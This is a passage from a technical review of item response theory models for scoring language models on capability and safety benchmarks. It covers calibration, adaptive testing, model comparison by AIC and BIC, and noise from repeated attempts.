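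These standard errors treat the item parameters as known. In practice, analysts estimate them from the answers of other language models, and there may be few such models. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their items on 102. Even if the abilities of all 102 models were known exactly and equaled the item's difficulty, the standard error of the estimated difficulty would be about 0.20 for an item with a discrimination of 1. With 30 models it would be 0.37. Testing a new model on more items reduces the effect of these errors on its ability estimate, but repeating the same items does not.

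### When language models take different tests

Language models do not always answer the same items, for example when hospitals cannot share patient data or when security testers adapt their questions to the system they are attacking (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*).

Suppose two language models both have $\theta=0$. The first answers only four-option items of difficulty −1, and the second only four-option items of difficulty 1. The 1PL predicts 73% correct for the first and 27% for the second, which correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1. An analyst who fits a single-noise-scale model with the same utility gap on every item then gets

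$$\beta\Delta=\ln 3+1\approx 2.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\Delta=\ln 3-1\approx 0.10$$

Two equally able language models now appear to differ in $\beta$ by a factor of 21, and the second seems to be almost guessing. Comparing their raw accuracy would be just as misleading.

Knowing the item parameters removes the error. If the analyst knows that the difficulties are −1 and 1, the 1PL gives $\theta=0$ for both language models. Accurate, independently measured utility gaps would also remove the error in $\beta$.

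If the item parameters are unknown, the analyst needs some overlap between the two sets of responses, such as a third language model that has answered both tests. If it gets 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, its log-odds differ by 2, so under the 1PL the tests differ in difficulty by 2. The log-odds of the first two language models also differ by 2, so their abilities must be equal. Items that the first two language models have both answered can also link the tests.

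However, the correction depends on the item response model. Under Ramsay's quotient model, the third language model's results imply that the gap on the easy test is 2.8 times the gap on the hard one. Dividing the factor of 21 by 2.8 still leaves the first language model with an apparent $\beta$ 7.5 times that of the second. A fourth language model that took both tests could help decide between the two corrections. The 1PL predicts that its log-odds would also differ by 2 between the tests, while the quotient model predicts that the ratio of its gaps would again be 2.8.

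When all the language models answer the same full test, there is no difference in difficulty to correct for, and the 1PL ranks them in the same order as accuracy does.

### Tests on few or different items

Truong and colleagues tested the 1PL on 22 datasets, with 172 language models and 217,268 questions. In one experiment they drew two separate sets of 50 questions, estimated a language model's ability from the first set, and predicted its answers on the second. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The 1PL's predictions had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.50, which is no better than chance, for predictions based on the language model's average score.

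The 0.50 follows from the design, because the average score predicts the same probability for every question and cannot rank them. The 0.78 is also weaker evidence about ability than it seems. For any one language model, changing $\theta$ moves all the 1PL's predictions up or down but leaves the order of the questions unchanged, so an AUC calculated within one language model depends only on the difficulties. What the experiment does show is that question difficulty carries over from the calibration data to a new language model's answers. That counts against the strictest single-noise-scale model, which would make the same constant prediction as the average score when all questions have the same number of options. (Truong and colleagues did not fit a $\beta$, so this is an inference.)

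Their second experiment is a better test of $\theta$ and closely resembles the example of the two tests. For each dataset, they left one language model out of the calibration, then scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The 1PL estimates captured the ability implied by the full dataset, while the average scores often missed it by a wide margin. The criterion was lenient, though, because a method passed if the spread of its estimates included the full-dataset value, which is easier with a wide spread.

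Truong and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, using numerical representations from the language model Llama-3-8B. The predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated from answers, so an evaluator could place a new question on an existing scale before any language model has answered it. They also had a language model write new questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For eight language models not used in the calibration, abilities estimated from the original questions and from the generated questions had a correlation of about 0.81. This comparison tests whether estimates of $\theta$ stay similar when the questions change, though it covers only a small number of models.

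Evaluators can also use adaptive testing, which uses Fisher information to choose each item based on the answers so far. Truong and colleagues found that this cut the number of questions needed for 95% reliability by 53% on average, and by up to 86%. They simulated 200 test takers with normally distributed abilities, so these figures show how much adaptive testing can reduce the number of questions if the 1PL is correct.

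Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive selection on real language models. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks and followed six other language models through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, always picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate. They also applied the 2PL to randomly chosen items to separate the effect of scoring from that of item choice.

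| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| 2PL ability, random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| 2PL ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank distance measures how far a language model's predicted rank is from its rank on another benchmark for the same capability, such as MMLU for ARC Challenge. Fluctuation measures how much the training curve moves from step to step, relative to its overall change. Lower values are better for both measures.

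With 10 items, Fluid Benchmarking improves on accuracy by 9.9 places, and 2PL scoring accounts for 5.9 of them. With 500 items, the improvement is only 0.8 places. Hofmann and colleagues ranked language models on the second benchmark by accuracy, so the comparison did not favour IRT. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a rank distance of 9.1, which leaves the 2PL a small advantage even when there is no need to limit the number of items.

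With 500 random items, however, 2PL scores fluctuated slightly more than accuracy did, and only the choice of items reduced the fluctuation. This agrees with the information formula, in which precision depends on how well the items match the language model. It also partly answers the 2024 complaint by Lovish Madaan and colleagues that IRT-based methods were a "false promise" because they had made results less stable. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in earlier methods with fixed item sets, but not in adaptive ones.

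The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. In one run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring language models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

A fixed calibration stops working for language models much stronger than those it was fitted to. If none of the 102 language models solved an item, the 2PL cannot estimate its difficulty, and Hofmann and colleagues note that all such items in effect receive the same maximum difficulty. Adaptive testing would quickly select these items for a much stronger language model. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on older language models without post-training, so applying their method to the best systems of 2026 would require a new calibration.

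### Whether rankings depend on the scoring model

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), which compares 72 ranking methods with a ranking by average accuracy. In its data, 20 reasoning models (counting three effort settings of one system separately) each answered 120 competition maths problems, in four sets of 30, 80 times per problem.

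The 1PL ranked the language models in exactly the same order as accuracy did on all four sets, with or without a prior on ability. Sufficiency predicts this match because every model answered every problem equally often. A version of the 1PL that averages over an assumed distribution of abilities gave nearly the same order.

The 2PL changed the order somewhat on every set, and the 3PL sometimes changed it more. Hariri and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. For the 3PL, $\tau$ was 0.842 on the 2024 AIME problems and 0.789 on those from the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad. With 20 language models and no ties, this means that 15 of the 190 pairs changed places on the AIME problems and 20 on the Brown problems. The AIME problems ask for an integer instead of offering options, so lucky guesses should be rare, and estimating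 a guessing floor there may mostly have added noise.

The number of answers per problem can matter more than the choice of model. With one answer per problem instead of 80, the best method on the AIME 2024 set reached an average $\tau$ of only 0.78 against the 80-answer accuracy ranking. Ranking by a cautious lower bound on 1PL ability gave the most repeatable single-answer rankings on three of the four sets, meaning they agreed most closely with the same method's 80-answer ranking. However, Hariri and colleagues found that a repeatable method could still rank models differently than accuracy does.

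Different methods can rank language models differently no matter how much data they have. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight questions and three language models, which solve six, five and two of them. The Rasch model (1PL) ranks the language models by number correct, so it puts the first on top. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to pairwise wins, puts the second above the first, because the first loses to the third on two questions and the second never does. Repeating the eight questions any number of times changes neither ranking. The two models share a formula, but the Bradley–Terry fit uses only questions on which exactly one of a pair succeeds.

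### What an ability estimate does not show

The meaning of $\theta=0$ depends on where the analyst sets the zero point. Most analysts set it at the average respondent's ability, but Hariri and colleagues set it at the average item difficulty, so a language model with $\theta=0$ has an even chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty.

Published indices make similar choices. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index with IRT and anchors it at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A score of 140 is therefore halfway between those two systems, but a system that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

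Even the shape of a trend depends on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method behind the index, combines results from many benchmarks and finds that estimated capabilities rise linearly over time. Reporting $e^{\theta}$ instead of $\theta$ would leave the data and predictions unchanged, but the growth would be exponential. The finding describes how the odds of success have changed, but it cannot establish that capability itself grows at a constant rate.

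Comparing ability estimates from separately fitted tests requires linking, which puts them on a common scale using something the tests share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links subsets of a large benchmark by shifting each subset's scale until the results match for the language models that answered every subset. Dhar and colleagues link versions of a benchmark in different languages using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Linking through shared items cannot detect a change that affects all items equally. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, language models would appear to have lower ability in that language.

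A single scale can also hide a decline in one area. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one 2PL across all six benchmarks, the estimated ability of the language model Amber-6.7B rose during training even though its performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the 2PL gives the language model with the higher $\theta$ a better chance on every item. The 2PL therefore cannot represent progress in one area alongside decline in another.

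$\theta$ also does not identify why a model succeeds. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, an IRT model could perfectly fit the answers to a coding benchmark taken from the web even though the underlying quantity was memorisation. Truong and colleagues found that training compute predicts $\theta$ well, and suggested that ability may reflect how closely a language model matches internet text. They did not test this hypothesis, and their result would also fit a link between training compute and better reasoning.

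Truong and colleagues estimated an ability $\theta$ of 0.99 on AIR-Bench for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for the November 2023 version. Under the 1PL, a request that the June version handled safely 90% of the time would get a safe response from the November version 77% of the time. The later version may have been more willing to help with harmful requests, or it may have declined them in ways the grading missed. Only reading the responses could show which.

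## Which model fits benchmark response tables

Researchers who fit an item response model to benchmark answers must choose how many parameters to give each item. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the answers used in estimation, so researchers check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. In tables with many answers per item, they have found that items differ in discrimination, but these differences explain far less than differences in difficulty do. A table with few language models has too little data to estimate every item's discrimination precisely.

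### How researchers compare fits

Most comparisons start from the log-likelihood. A likelihood-ratio test gives the probability that the extra parameters would raise the log-likelihood by at least the observed amount if the simpler model were true. In large samples, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a nat on average. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) selects the larger model when the gain exceeds one nat per added parameter. For the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the threshold is $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats per added parameter, where $n$ is the sample size.

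It is not obvious what to count as the sample size of a response table. With 170 language models and 500 items, BIC requires each added parameter to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.6 nats if the sample size is the number of language models, or by more than 5.7 nats if it is the number of answers.

Held-out prediction avoids this choice. The analyst estimates the parameters from some of the answers and scores the model's predictions of the rest, so fitting noise makes the predictions less accurate. The result still depends on whether the analyst holds out single answers, whole items or whole language models.

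### Evidence that discrimination differs between items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL on their eight safety benchmarks, using answers from about 170 language models per benchmark. Five of the benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) test whether a language model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC covers harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness. The researchers dropped unanswered items and items on which every language model scored the same, leaving 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

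The table shows how much better the 2PL did than the 1PL. Positive numbers favour the 2PL. The last column is the gain in log-likelihood per added slope, calculated from the published AIC differences.

| Benchmark | Items | Advantage by AIC | Advantage by BIC | Gain per slope (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ORSC | 200 | 748 | 125 | 2.87 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | 1,088 | −280 | 2.24 |
| HarmBench | 296 | 615 | −304 | 2.04 |
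| AdvBench | 520 | 1,005 | −632 | 1.97 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | 903 | −1,560 | 1.56 |
| AHB | 676 | 578 | −1,539 | 1.43 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | 787 | −3,319 | 1.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 460 | −2,089 | 1.28 |

Every gain is well above the half nat expected from a useless slope, so the likelihood-ratio test rejects equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below $10^{-109}$. Every gain also exceeds AIC's threshold of 1. BIC's threshold is about 2.6 here because the researchers counted language models as the sample. Only the gain on Health-ORSC exceeds it, so BIC favors the 1PL on the other seven benchmarks. If the researchers had counted answers instead, BIC would have favored the 1PL on all eight.

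Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attributed the BIC result to BIC's heavy penalty on extra parameters and chose the 2PL, noting that the fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within every benchmark. That spread overstates the true differences, because estimation error would make the fitted discriminations vary even if the true ones were equal.

The cohort includes 36 Qwen and 19 Mistral models, and related language models probably share errors, which inflates the gain. If every language model had one exact duplicate in the table, a useless slope would gain 1 nat instead of 0.5. But duplication would explain TruthfulQA's gain of 1.28 nats only if the table held about 2.6 copies of every language model, and Health-ORSC's gain would require nearly six. Equal discrimination is therefore very unlikely, although the size of the real differences is harder to establish.

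Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had many more answers per item in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 61 configurations of 16 language models on 315 prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, with each prompt in ten languages. A configuration is one model at one of up to four sampling settings. With ten attempts at each prompt in each language, they collected 1.9 million responses. Their item response model includes terms for each language and for each prompt in each language, so a prompt can be harder in Thai than in English.

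The log-likelihood was −300,178 with one slope for all prompts and −285,081 with a slope for each prompt, a gain of 48 nats per slope. This time the 2PL also had the better BIC, even though the threshold was 7.2 nats per slope because the researchers counted every response. The estimated discriminations ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, with a mean of 2.72.

The multilingual study seems to provide much stronger evidence than the eight safety benchmarks mostly because it has more responses, about 6,100 per slope compared with about 170. Per response, the slopes improved the log-likelihood by 0.008 nats in the multilingual study and by 0.008 to 0.017 nats on the eight benchmarks. Many of the 6,100 responses are also repeats from the same language model, so they are less informative about how a prompt would separate new models.

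The 1PL and the 2PL gave very similar ability estimates, with a correlation of 0.977 between the two sets of $\theta$. This suggests that unequal slopes matter more for choosing or checking individual prompts than for comparing language models overall.

They can still matter for close rankings. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrates the 3PL on answers from more than 3,000 language models and checks whether two random halves of a benchmark rank them alike. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the correlation between the halves was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for estimated ability. On HellaSwag, it was already 0.994 for accuracy and rose to 0.996 for ability. Estimated ability also ranked models more consistently across related tests. The correlation between the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K and the elementary maths questions in MMLU was 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738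 for ability.

The 1PL ranks language models by accuracy when they all answer the same items, so this in effect compares the 1PL with the 3PL. It supports weighting items unequally, but it does not separate the effect of the slopes from that of the guessing floor. The researchers had also removed items that correlated poorly with the total score, so the remaining slopes probably varied less than in the original benchmarks.

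### Whether a guessing floor helps

On the eight safety benchmarks, the 3PL had a lower AIC than the 2PL only on HarmBench, by 60 points. No model with more parameters than the 2PL had the lowest BIC on any of them. HarmBench has no answer options to guess from, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging of some responses had the same effect as a guessing floor. They also tried a four-parameter model (4PL), which adds a ceiling so that even a very able language model can fail. It never had the lowest AIC or BIC. On several benchmarks its log-likelihood was lower than the 3PL's, which cannot happen if the software has found the best estimates. Fitting the 4PL meant estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from some 170 rows.

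The results for capability benchmarks are mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* compares the 2PL and 3PL in adaptive tests that stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a set limit. The next table shows the results for the strictest limit, 0.1. Ability error is the average distance between the adaptive test's ability estimate and the estimate based on all items. Accuracy error is the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy on the full benchmark.

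| Benchmark | Items, 2PL | Items, 3PL | Ability error, 2PL | Ability error, 3PL | Accuracy error, 2PL | Accuracy error, 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 198 | 70 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| TruthfulQA | 61 | 48 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 70 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ARC | 135 | 89 | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| HellaSwag | 81 | 41 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

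The 2PL had the smaller ability error on four of the five benchmarks, but it used 1.4 to 2.8 times as many items as the 3PL on those four. With the loosest limit, 0.3, the two models used the same number of items on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The 3PL had the smaller ability error on all three, but the difference was large only on TruthfulQA (0.071 against 0.097).

If the floor represented guessing, it should help most on WinoGrande, where a random guess is right half the time, and least on GSM8K, which asks for a number. The two models perform similarly on GSM8K, but on WinoGrande the 2PL predicts accuracy better at all three limits, again with more items.

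Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give further reason to doubt that the floor measures guessing. They fitted a 4PL to 12 language models' answers on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. The average floor was 0.26 on ARC-Challenge and 0.24 on both HellaSwag and MMLU, close to the 0.25 expected from random choice among four options. But it was 0.15 on both GPQA Diamond, which also has four options, and GSM8K, where a lucky guess is almost impossible. One four-option psychology question had a floor of 0.75. The question's text is available online, and the researchers suspect that some language models had seen it in training.

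The estimated floor therefore seems to reflect anything that helps weak language models succeed, including memorised answers and lenient grading. The Boltzmann-rational model sets the floor from the number of options alone. That would fit the averages for ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, but it would not explain the psychology question.

### When there are few language models and many items

School tests often have thousands of test takers, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of items and a few dozen language models. A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for the 2PL. Suppose the abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution, and an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Each answer then provides on average 0.144 units of information about the discrimination, so with $N$ language models

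$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat a)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.144\,N}}$$

The standard error is about 0.05 with 3,000 language models, 0.20 with 170 and 0.76 with 12. With 12 models, the data could hardly distinguish an item with a discrimination of 0.5 from one with a discrimination of 2.

Some items have no finite slope estimate. If every language model above some ability solves an item and every one below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. This is more likely to happen by chance when there are few language models. The item would then look extremely informative, so a method that selects items by discrimination would choose it early.

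Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. These figures are averages over ten random splits, and they suggest that much of the items' high estimated discrimination was due to chance.

To fix this, the researchers put priors on the item parameters too, which pull in extreme estimates. They used a log-normal prior for discrimination, which also keeps it positive, and a normal prior for the item's intercept, which sets the log-odds of success at ability zero. With these priors, the 25 selected items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Most of the other parameters barely changed. Even with 170 language models, an analyst who selects items by discrimination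 should not estimate it from the data alone.

With still fewer respondents, the 1PL may be the better choice. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied IRT to grading long answers in finance, health, law and other fields. Its items are rubric criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The 1PL had the best AIC and BIC in five of six datasets. Each of those five had 6 or 15 AI systems as respondents and at least 254 criteria. The sixth used 1,314 graded outputs as respondents instead of systems, and there the 2PL had the best AIC and the 1PL had the best BIC.

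Fifteen systems are too few to reveal differences of a realistic size in how well the criteria discriminate, so these results do not show that they discriminate equally well. On the eight safety benchmarks, letting slopes vary improved the fit by 0.005 to 0.014 nats per answer more than a useless slope would. If slopes varied that much elsewhere, AIC would start to favour the 2PL at somewhere between 35 and 110 language models, and BIC at between about 140 and 580, taking the number of language models as the sample size. These thresholds are rough because they assume large-sample behaviour and unrelated language models, but they explain why AIC and BIC can favour the 2PL on large leaderboards and not on small ones.

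Chen and colleagues still used a 2PL to select criteria, with a strong prior that puts 95% of discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7. They attribute its usefulness to finding criteria of suitable difficulty and do not claim to have recovered individual discriminations. This seems a sensible compromise, because a 2PL with a tight enough prior behaves almost like a 1PL, and the estimated discriminations can differ more as more data arrive.

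Held-out prediction gives similar results for very small cohorts. Zhou and colleagues estimated parameters from 60% of the answers in their dataset, used 20% for tuning and predicted the rest. With 12 language models, this left about seven answers per item for estimation. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the 1PL predicted 72.2% of the held-out answers correctly, the 2PL 71.7%, the 3PL 72.2% and the 4PL 72.1%. Extra parameters gave no consistent benefit under three other standard estimation methods either.

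The estimation method mattered more. The researchers' own method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to produce the abilities and another to produce the item parameters, then combines them with the usual IRT formula. It predicted 79.5% of the answers correctly with the 1PL, 75.6% with the 2PL and 80.0% with the 4PL, so even here more parameters did not reliably help. The network shares weights across all items, and training stops when validation performance no longer improves. Both probably limit overfitting, as a prior would.

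Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the item parameters were stable by refitting the model on random subsets of the items. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. However, the same 12 language models had answered every subset, so this does not show that the parameters would hold for other language models. Splitting the language models, as in the test on AdvBench and HarmBench, is the more demanding check.

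Adding abilities instead of item parameters can cause the same problem. tinyBenchmarks, an earlier project that shortened several popular benchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that the tinyBenchmarks model had RMSEA values between 364 and 647. RMSEA measures misfit, and analysts normally accept values up to 0.08. Values as large as those for tinyBenchmarks suggest that the estimation failed altogether. The paper's own 3PL, which estimated one ability per model from thousands of language models, had values from 0.04 to 0.07.

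### Shorter tests

The main practical use of item parameters is to replace a long benchmark with a few well-chosen items. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a quarter of the language models in each of 20 random splits, calibrated the items on the rest, and predicted the held-out models' full scores. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This used 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

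The advantage shrinks quickly as tests get longer. With 25 items it was between 4% and 21%, and by 50 items random subsets did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score on all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, adaptive tests had 22% less error at 25 items, and random subsets matched them at about 55. One likely reason is that a random sample of 50 items represents a benchmark fairly well, while a test built around a single ability can miss other things that affect the full score. An evaluator who can run a few hundred items per benchmark gains little from the 2PL.

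An adaptive test also matches the difficulty of items to the language model, so these savings are not direct evidence for unequal discrimination. Chen and colleagues made large savings on a dataset where AIC and BIC both preferred equal slopes. On financial decision tasks, they needed 49 criteria to reproduce the ranking of 15 systems to a set standard, compared with 131 when criteria were chosen at random. Comparing adaptive tests based on the 1PL and 2PL, with the same language models and number of items, would show how much the slopes contribute.

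Item selection may help most when language models are close in ability. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of strong language models with a ranking based on human preferences. Agreement was poor with all 41,871 items (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.24) but rose to 0.90 with the 1,000 items that had the most Fisher information. These values imply that the comparison covered only seven language models, and that item selection reduced the number of pairs ordered differently from the human ranking from eight to one, out of 21. The researchers had calibrated the items on the same language models, so the result needs to be tested on new ones.

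Fitted curves can also reveal odd answer patterns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used them to detect most cases in which prompts had made language models unusually cautious on selected items.

### Whether one ability is enough

All the models compared so far give each language model a single ability on a given benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one number could summarize a language model's abilities on all eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate ability on each benchmark for 134 language models and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

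HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB measure refusal strictness in one direction, and OR-Bench-Hard measures it in the opposite direction. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but each correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form the truthfulness factor, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation of 0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC form the third factor, which correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness and is less clearly separate.

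The researchers consider at least two abilities well established and the third less certain. When they fitted models with several abilities directly to the individual answers, the two-ability model had the best BIC. For language models left out of the calibration, the log loss per answer was 0.416 nats with one ability, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four.

The negative correlations rule out a single $\beta$ for all eight benchmarks if the answer keys define utility. With positive utility gaps, a higher $\beta$ raises the chance of success on every item, so a language model that does better on HarmBench should also do better on OR-Bench-Hard. The same argument rules out a single $\theta$. An analyst could instead treat refusal as the better option on every prompt, harmful or not, which would give OR-Bench-Hard items negative gaps. But $\beta$ would then measure readiness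 to refuse, and it still could not explain why truthfulness varies independently.

Zhang and colleagues found that a single ability fitted MultiJail well. This is compatible with the three factors, because MultiJail almost entirely tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A single ability may be adequate for such a benchmark even if it fails for one that mixes several kinds of behaviour.

### One success rate per language model

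The 1PL and 2PL both give every item its own difficulty, so comparing them tests only whether items differ in slope. The comparison provides little evidence about a single-noise-scale model, which has no fitted difficulties. The strictest version of that model assumes equal utility gaps and equal numbers of options, and it can be tested by fitting each language model with one success rate for all items.

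Zhang and colleagues included this prediction among their baselines, though they did not describe it as a model of Boltzmann-rational choice. The table gives the AUC of each method, counting safe responses as right answers:

| Prediction from | Random answers held out | One language held out | One model family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate per configuration | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| One rate per prompt and language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
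| IRT with language terms | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

A single rate per configuration does better than chance, since some language models are safer than others. But a separate rate for each prompt and language, which ignores the language model, does much better. It also beats the IRT model for a new family of language models, whose abilities are not yet known. For a new language, the IRT model can still use what it learned about the prompts and language models, and it clearly beats the constant rate.

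The size of the gap depends on which language models are tested. Most configurations in this study refused more than 90% of the prompts. A wider mix of safe and unsafe language models would make the constant rates more informative.

Log loss shows how much difficulty contributes compared with discrimination. The published rates of unsafe responses imply that one constant rate per configuration would have a log loss of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 nats per answer. The log-likelihoods above correspond to about 0.157 nats for the 1PL with its language terms, and 0.149 when each prompt also has its own slope. Letting difficulty vary between prompts and languages therefore removes something like 0.1 nats, and the slopes remove another 0.008. (The first of these figures is an estimate, because the study does not report a log loss for the constant rates.)

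Even without a fitted model, the spread of pass rates between items can count against the strictest version. If language model $i$ succeeds on every item at the same rate $p_i$, the share of $N$ language models that pass a given item has variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate. With 170 language models and an average of 70%, the standard deviation is at most 3.5 percentage points, so about 95% of items should have pass rates between 63% and 77%. A benchmark with many items that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails is incompatible with this.

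Such differences can come from translation errors. For a MultiJail prompt about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, the Bengali version drew safe responses only 43% of the time, against an average of about 91% across harm categories. A native speaker found that the translation was about how to warm a car, which is a harmless request, so the low rate reflects a faulty item more than unreliable language models.

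The looser version of the single-noise-scale model, which allows unequal utility gaps, can account for unequal pass rates. None of these studies fitted this version or measured the gaps independently, so its predictive accuracy on these benchmarks is unknown. However, the fitted item parameters allow a partial check of its prediction that harder items have flatter curves.

The estimates from Zhou and colleagues give mixed support to the single-noise-scale model. Across their four multiple-choice benchmarks, mean discrimination is lower on harder benchmarks, as the model predicts. It is 0.86 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest, 1.20 for MMLU, and nearly 1.3 for the two easiest, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Among individual items, however, discrimination is lower at both extremes of difficulty, whereas the model predicts that the easiest items have the steepest curves. Neither pattern is strong evidence.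 Ambiguous questions could explain the flat curves on GPQA Diamond, and with only 12 language models, almost none of the answers to a very easy item come from a language model with ability near the item's difficulty, where the slope would show.

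## What repeated attempts at the same question show

A language model that scores about 50% on a benchmark with one answer per item may have a 50% chance on each item, or it may always solve half the items and never the other half. If it gets ten attempts at each item, it solves $1-0.5^{10}=99.9\%$ of the items at least once in the first case and still only 50% in the second.

When a response table has only one answer from each language model to each item, an item response model fitted to it cannot show why the chance of success is 0.5 at a given ability. Every language model of that ability may succeed on half of its attempts at the item, or half of them may always solve it while the others never do.

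### Variation within and between items

Write $p_j$ for a language model's chance of success on item $j$, and $\bar p$ for the average over $N$ items. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen item has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between items}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{within items}}$$

The total variance depends only on accuracy, so it is 0.25 in both of the cases above. All of it lies within items in the first case and between items in the second. Two attempts per item are enough to estimate this split over a benchmark, because the chance that two attempts at the same item give different results is twice the within-item variance.

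Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the within-item part "prediction noise" and the between-item part "data noise". Wang measured both on the difference in score between two language models, for more than 100,000 pairs. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each language model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

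These ratios show how much evaluators can gain by averaging over attempts. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two typical language models must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated and uses one answer per problem. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The ratios do not mean that the items are nearly equal in difficulty. If two models find the same items hard, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty, leaving only the differences between the models as data noise.

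For a single language model, the split is more even. Wang grouped language models by accuracy and found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$. This distribution is U-shaped, with many items near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. Its variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/2$, so half of the variance in responses lies between items and half within them. The U-shape is more pronounced for better models, while the distribution for very weak ones usually has a single peak. Pooling models with similar accuracy may make intermediate success rates look more common than they are, since an item that one model always solves and another never solves gets a rate of 50%.

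*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring each system separately, with 64 attempts per question. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. GAIA tests assistants that use tools, and FRAMES tests whether a system can find and combine facts from several documents. Both systems in the table could search the web. The last column is calculated from the published variances.

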